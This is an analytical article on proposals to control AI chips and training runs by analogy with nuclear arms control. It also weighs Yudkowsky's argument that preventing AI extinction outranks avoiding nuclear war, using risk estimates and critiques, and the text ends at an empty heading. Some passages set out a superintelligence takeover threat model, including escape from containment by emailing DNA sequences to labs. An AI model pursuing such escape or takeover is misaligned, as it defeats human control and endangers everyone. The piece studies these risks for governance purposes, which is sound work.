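# Treating large-scale AI development as a nuclear-level threat: proposals for international controls on chips and training

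## AI chips, training runs and the nuclear controls used as a model

Under proposals for international control of AI compute, governments would limit the most powerful AI systems by controlling the hardware developers need to build them. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed versions ranging from a register of bulk AI chip owners to a worldwide ban on the largest training runs. Some proponents worry mostly about misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The strictest plans come from people who fear that humans might permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The strongest form of the argument is that preventing an AI catastrophe should take priority over preventing nuclear war.

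Most of the plans take nuclear arms control as their model because it relies on controlling physical materials. Governments could not keep the physics of the bomb secret for long, but they had more success controlling uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that AI chips could be controlled in a similar way. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and talent is hard to measure, but a chip is a physical object whose holder can keep others from using it.

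### How developers train and run a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

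Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The result is a file of weights.

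The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it. One step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) set out two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the model's architecture. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way through the network, and correcting the weights takes roughly twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all:

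training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × running time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

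*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a pre-training run that took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. Each chip averaged 65.5 trillion operations per second, only 21% of its peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying the chip-hours by this average speed gives a total of 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

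The hardware method is more useful for arms control. Anyone who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can work out, without seeing the developer's code, the largest training run the site could have completed. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days at 16-bit precision. The limit is about twice as high at 8-bit precision, which uses coarser numbers, so a rule written in FLOP also has to specify the precision.

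FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats total FLOP as a rough proxy for what a model can do and FLOP per second as a sign of what a group of chips could train. Laws and draft treaties use both measures. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP, while a compute cap is an amount no one may exceed.

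*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the figure for xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. It also found that training compute for frontier language models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run the size of Grok 4's would take a single H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak about 40,000 years, or 100,000 H100s working at the same rate less than five months.

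Developers therefore use clusters, groups of AI chips joined by fast networking to share one task. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the neural network, and the chips continually exchange corrections. Slow links leave chips idle, so a cluster usually sits on one site, which makes it hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee; a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had an estimated 7% of its capacity. Such comparisons need a common unit because chips differ so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

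Running a model after training is called inference. It needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, and Sastry and colleagues guessed that a few dozen chips might be enough for one copy of a large model. Serving the public takes far more chips. Epoch AI's median estimate, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), is that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, experiments used more of its research and development compute than final training runs did.

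The same chips can train AI models and run them, which complicates drafting a treaty. Counting chips does not show whether they are being used for a forbidden training run or to operate a chatbot. Post-training makes the two uses harder to distinguish, because much of it consists of the model generating text, as it does for customers. Models that reason at length before answering also give better results with more compute at the time of use, and a limit on training does not directly restrict this gain.

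### Who makes the chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts roughly 20 million shipped by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of these by number and over 66% by computing capacity.

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC joins the memory and processor in one package. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*,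 see no alternative supplier of comparable scale or yield for this step.

Each step took so long to master that few firms do this work. ASML's machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and chip fabrication now works at close to the scale of single atoms. A newcomer would have to spend at that level for years with nothing to sell, and buyers want the newest chips. Performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, so a factory one or two generations behind makes chips that cost far more to use.

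Monitors could count AI chips more easily at advanced packaging than at fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The fabrication lines mostly serve phones and other products, while nearly everything that goes through advanced packaging ends up in an AI chip.

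Koopmanschap and Barten think so few factories make AI chips that it is feasible today to track every new chip and, in the worst case, to halt production. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for the next few years. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, is already a partial exception. Its Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up around 6% of the chips produced in 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that production may become less concentrated before engineers finish the on-chip devices that treaty inspectors would want.

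Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. Epoch AI's researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The stock also grows quickly. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

### Nuclear controls from 1946 onwards

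A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. That isotope makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 3 to 5% of the uranium in fuel for most power reactors, and typically about 90% of the uranium in weapons. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

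That overlap led an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to conclude in March 1946 that inspecting national nuclear industries would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving harmless work to individual countries. Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He had added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto.

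The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the proposed international authority was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. The Soviet government thought the plan would open its territory to foreign inspectors while preserving an American monopoly in the meantime, and declined to endorse it in December 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An AI agreement that left one country with the best models while its rivals stopped work would invite the same objection.

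Later arrangements were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owns no reactors or enrichment plants. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 provides the legal basis for most of these checks. It allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, but they agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

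Article III also bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries outside these checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on that clause, under which countries could buy advanced chips in large quantities only if an international agency found them compliant. The NPT has had mixed results. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments expected in the 1960s.

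The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, rest on bookkeeping. For each part of a plant the operator declares what was there at the start of a period and what came in and went out, and inspectors compare the books with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency compares any gap between recorded and measured nuclear material with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much weapon-usable material within about a month, but measurement error makes this harder at large plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms,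 or ten significant quantities, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared plant by checking accounts of declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while a member of the NPT. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Proposals for AI similarly combine methods for monitoring declared chips with a search for hidden ones. For declared chips, Ansari considers the IAEA's practice the right standard, which is to use equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, since no one can build tamper-proof equipment.

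The United States and the Soviet Union were both keeping their weapons, so they used other methods to check each other. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, stationing inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory to try out methods of verifying a limit on explosive yield. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar trials for compute before any treaty depends on the methods.

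Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined three types of nuclear agreement and reached a fairly hopeful conclusion that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. The preparation is substantial. It involves developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly once they wanted to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, contrasts Baker's view with that of writers who doubt that AI checks could ever be as robust as nuclear ones. The doubters have some historical support on timing, since the nuclear rules developed over decades and mostly in response to crises.

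### Where the comparison holds

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Data corresponds to the uranium fed into the centrifuges, and the trained model to the enriched uranium. On this reading, the facilities resemble each other most and the end products least.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and scarcity | Enrichment needs large, expensive plants | An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and demand exceeds supply | Yes |
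| Producers | Few countries enrich uranium | One firm makes the lithography machines, one fabricates nearly all leading chips, three make the memory | Yes |
| Counting | By weight, with measurement error | In whole units, with serial numbers | Yes, and chips are easier |
| Detection in transit | Gives off radiation | Gives off none | No |
| Civilian use | Mostly in licensed nuclear facilities | Millions of chips in ordinary commercial use | No |
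| Improvement | Physics sets how much a bomb needs | Performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years | No |
| Product | A bomb, which someone must build each time | A file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy | No |

The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the nuclear material remains hard to get. Model weights contain the result of the whole training run, so a moderately skilled person who downloads or steals them doesn't need the large cluster used for training. Chip controls therefore have to work before anyone obtains the weights that way. Afterwards they can only restrict how many copies people run, and a few dozen chips running copies are much harder to find than a hundred thousand used for training.

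AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is based on physics that every government accepts. Scher and colleagues, who want strict limits on training, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of performance. A limit in FLOP is therefore a judgement about risk, which negotiators would have to agree on and keep revising.

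## The 2023 argument that AI risk outranks nuclear war

Where governments should set a limit on AI training depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what they would give up to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, took the most extreme well-known position in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. He wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

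### What Yudkowsky and the Center for AI Safety asked for

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter published that day, which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought such a pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power allowed for training, then lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

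Yudkowsky wanted states to make explicit in their diplomacy that AI risk outranks nuclear war. He also argued that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described this as a proposal to threaten countries with nuclear attack. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in notes he added over the next two days. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The risk he had in mind was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after others had stopped its project by conventional means. He also wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

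Two months later, hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others had worked on nuclear dangers, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter.

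Placing AI risk "alongside" nuclear war commits a signatory to much less than placing it "above". The statement contains no policy or probability, and a person could sign it while refusing to accept any increase in the risk of nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, came closest to a nuclear comparison in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he said that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Governments can work on both dangers at once unless enforcing a limit on AI could itself start a war, which is the case Yudkowsky was writing about.

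### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky spent most of the article on the danger of superintelligence and left the comparison with nuclear war largely implicit. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will probably kill everyone.
2. A full nuclear war would kill billions of people but leave survivors who could rebuild.
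3. Extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all future generations.
4. An enforced worldwide limit on training would make extinction by AI substantially less likely.
5. States should therefore accept some added risk of nuclear war if enforcing the limit requires it.

Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone starts from the fact that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights. He believes people could in principle build a superintelligence that cares about human life, but that no one yet knows how. Without that concern, he argues, an AI far more capable than people would use the world's matter and energy for its own purposes. Keeping it inside a computer would not help for long, in his view, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins from them.

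Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky stressed that there would be no second attempt at superintelligence because nobody would survive the first failure. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and GPT-4, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half that long. His argument is weakest in its confidence. Not knowing how to control a superintelligence is a reason for serious worry, but it doesn't establish that disaster is the "obvious" outcome, as he called it, and most AI researchers give far lower odds.

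The standard recent estimate of deaths from nuclear war comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and reduce harvests. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave roughly 3 billion of the world's about 8.2 billion people alive. It is much harder to model whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation.

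When asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superhuman AI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. He later deleted the tweet because he worried people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike. His answer goes well beyond accepting "some risk", and it makes sense only if losing future generations matters a great deal.

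The philosopher Derek Parfit made the classic case for counting people who would never be born if humanity died out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the largest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history. Some philosophers reject this argument because they hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing.

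### Comparing expected deaths

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose extinction by AI would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and a US-Russian nuclear war with its famine would kill 5 billion. A policy that raises the chance of such a war by one percentage point adds 50 million expected deaths (0.01 × 5 billion). To break even, it has to prevent 50 million expected deaths from AI, which is 0.61% of 8.2 billion. The chance of extinction must therefore fall by about 0.6 percentage points:

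required fall in extinction risk = rise in nuclear risk × (5 ÷ 8.2)

The result changes greatly if the war is smaller. If the likely conflict would kill 100 million people, a fall in extinction risk of only 0.012 percentage points would offset a one-point rise in the risk of war. The formula also assumes that both probabilities are fairly low. When extinction is likely anyway, it overstates the harm of war, because many of the war's victims would otherwise have died in the AI catastrophe. For someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky, even a certain nuclear war that left about 3 billion survivors would be the lesser evil if it reliably prevented superintelligence. His ranking is hard to defend without that level of confidence.

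Including future people in the formula raises the estimated loss from extinction, and also from nuclear war if survivors might never recover. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another ten thousand years with 100 million births a year, which makes a trillion future people. If the survivors of a nuclear war were certain to recover, the loss from extinction would be about 200 times the loss from the war, and a one-point rise in nuclear risk would break even with a fall in extinction risk of just 0.005 points. But if the war had a 10% chance of permanently preventing recovery, the expected loss would include 100 billion future lives, and the break-even point would rise to 0.1 points. As the assumed future grows longer, deaths among people now alive matter less, and the result comes to depend almost entirely on whether survivors of a nuclear war would recover.

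In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God is to exist, because the possible loss is infinite. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, reducing the risk of it takes priority over everything else, however small that risk is. The objection works against calculations dominated by lives in the distant future, but it has less force against the 0.6-point result, which counts only people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who are among the best-known critics of AI doom forecasts, accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for the 1% estimate.

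The formula also requires an estimate of how far the policy would reduce the risk of extinction, which is harder to find than the risk itself. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay, using asteroids as an example. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity may be close to zero if people would divert it in time, but that is no reason to cancel the diversion. For asteroids, one can calculate the risk with and without human action. AI has no baseline without human action, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

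People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% but expects countries to evade a ban would see no benefit that justifies a higher risk of war. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader replied that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say, they can't be confident in this one either.

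### Estimates of extinction risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful forecasting exercise on these risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

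The tournament's median estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war before 2100 was 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among nuclear specialists. In each case the corresponding figure for AI was about five times as high. But superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, giving it a 4% chance compared with about 2% for AI. These forecasts, which predate GPT-4, support the view that AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but not that it is more likely to cause mass death.

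Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority of very high figures raised the mean. Disempowerment includes outcomes in which people survive without control over their future, so the answers are not estimates of the probability of death. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to possible non-response bias, since researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer.

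Samples can differ much more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, asked of the audience before an event at Harvard. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a representative sample, and the wording specified that AI development would continue unimpeded.

Individual estimates by well-known researchers and executives also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Some meant extinction and others any permanent catastrophe, and they made different assumptions about how governments and companies would respond. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, use such figures to argue that experts agree the threat is serious.

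Several researchers at leading AI companies gave alarming estimates of extinction risk in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reported two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly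 put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

Williams's condition makes that figure more useful for judging a treaty, because the figure applies to a world without one. To calculate the treaty's benefit, a government would still need the same person's estimate for a world with the treaty.

In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). About two-thirds of Americans in a September poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Neither result is strong evidence of the true probability, but both are relevant to what governments could get their citizens to accept.

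*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than human experts do, but their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much of the same text, including published estimates by those experts.

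The table below applies the earlier formula to some of these estimates. It counts only people now alive, treats every outcome as extinction and assumes that a policy removes one-tenth of the AI risk. The last column gives the rise in the risk of a US-Russian nuclear war at which the policy breaks even.

| Source of the estimate | AI risk | Break-even rise in nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.06 points |
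| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.5 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5%, no date | 0.8 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2%, no date | 2.7 points |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% within a decade | More than 1.6 points |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50%, no date | 8 points |
| Yudkowsky | More than 95% | More than 15 points |

The results differ by a factor of about 250, even though every row assumes the policy is equally successful. Using the superforecasters' figure, almost any plan that risks war with a nuclear power fails the test, while using Yudkowsky's, a government could accept more than a one-in-seven chance of nuclear war. I chose the one-tenth arbitrarily to illustrate the arithmetic. A ban that worked perfectly would multiply every result by ten, and a ban that countries evaded would reduce them all to zero.

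### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. There are no past cases of an asteroid wiping out humanity either, but astronomers can calculate that risk from the physics of impacts and the frequency of smaller ones. No comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and the written explanations from the 2022 tournament contained much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

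Even a superforecaster could be badly wrong about the risk of extinction without any sign of it in their record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as accurate except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

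They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complained that Hubinger's 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it draws attention away from what the industry is doing now.

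An obvious reply is that a risk estimate of one in a million is no easier to defend than one of 10%, so a government that lets development continue is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, because a democratic state owes its citizens reasons they could reasonably accept. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

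That test separates the milder proposals from Yudkowsky's. A register of large chip owners costs little and could help enforce export controls even if superintelligence is never built. If the estimate of AI risk is wrong, accepting a higher risk of nuclear war would endanger billions of lives without any benefit.

VICE raised a different objection in 2023, that nuclear weapons already exist and their effects are known, while the danger Yudkowsky described was hypothetical. It also pointed to harms that AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests of Black people after police relied on facial recognition. Hendrycks had argued that governments could deal with immediate harms and extinction risk together. That is plausible for research funding or safety rules, but less so for a plan that might lead to war.

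Part of VICE's case is now much less convincing. It dismissed the models of 2023 as "stochastic parrots", programs that recombine text without understanding it, and called superintelligence a monster that Yudkowsky had invented. By October 2026, as Klainerman's essay records, mathematicians were debating whether OpenAI's latest results had destroyed their field. Such progress makes it much harder to dismiss superintelligence as too remote to plan for, though it doesn't show that AI will escape human control.

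### Whether AI belongs in the nuclear class

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and governments think about nuclear technology mainly in terms of its military use. Most uses of AI are commercial, so controls strict enough for a weapon would affect a large part of the economy.

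Horowitz and Kahn also think the strategic value of AI grows gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a slightly better AI model gives only a slightly greater advantage. A treaty against nuclear weapons can therefore rely on a clear line between having the bomb and not having it, but AI has no obvious equivalent. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for air travel.

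They allow one exception: a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI all-or-nothing like the bomb. They consider this idea ambiguous and unproven. Yudkowsky's argument is entirely about that exception, so their objection is stronger against nuclear-style control of today's AI than against a ban meant to prevent superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from their view of how technologies spread. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species with aims of their own. They develop the policy case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also published by the institute. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and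 sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. With AI, they argue, rivals catch up within months. A government determined to stop rivals from catching up would have to restrict downloadable models, then ordinary access to the most capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If training suddenly became much cheaper, that barrier would fail and leave society unprepared. They would rather work on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For cyberattacks, that means paying people to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

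Their argument is persuasive for misuse, where the danger comes from many people having access to a capable model, but it fits Yudkowsky's plan less well. Nonproliferation lets some countries keep a technology and tries to stop others from getting it, while Yudkowsky wanted nobody to train the most powerful models, so rivals would have no leader to catch up with. A society also cannot recover from extinction. Resilience might still make an AI takeover harder, for instance by closing the security holes an AI would exploit, but anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence will doubt that such defences would hold.

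The underlying disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work, will begin within two to ten years. The forecasters expect the resulting models to overcome most of the obstacles on which the "normal technology" view relies.

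Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit its effects. In their view, AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do.

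They have also begun testing whether AI can do the open-ended research that recursive self-improvement would require. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but when they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. A run of accepted papers would weaken their case against nuclear-style limits, although it would not show that such limits could work.

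## The first plans to license training and register hardware buyers

By the end of 2023, researchers and companies had published several detailed plans for limiting AI training. The plans differed most over whom governments should regulate: the developer who trains a model, the owner of the cluster, the cloud company that rents out computing time, or the firms that make and buy the chips. They also gave regulators different amounts of power. Under a reporting rule, a developer can go ahead with a training run as long as it tells the government. Under a licensing rule, it has to wait for approval, and under a ban no regulator can approve the run.

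### OpenAI's call for an inspection agency

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever then proposed an international authority modelled on the IAEA. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, test whether the developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely the developer could release a model. Companies could adopt some of these practices voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

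The three gave no figure for the threshold, but they wanted companies and open-source projects below it to stay free of licences and audits. Their agency, like the IAEA, would supervise a dangerous activity without ending it. They thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They suggested that developers might agree on a yearly limit to the growth of frontier capabilities, which would have constrained OpenAI more than inspections would. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking in *AI policy window* for mandatory US rules based on what a model can do.

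### A single laboratory for advanced AI

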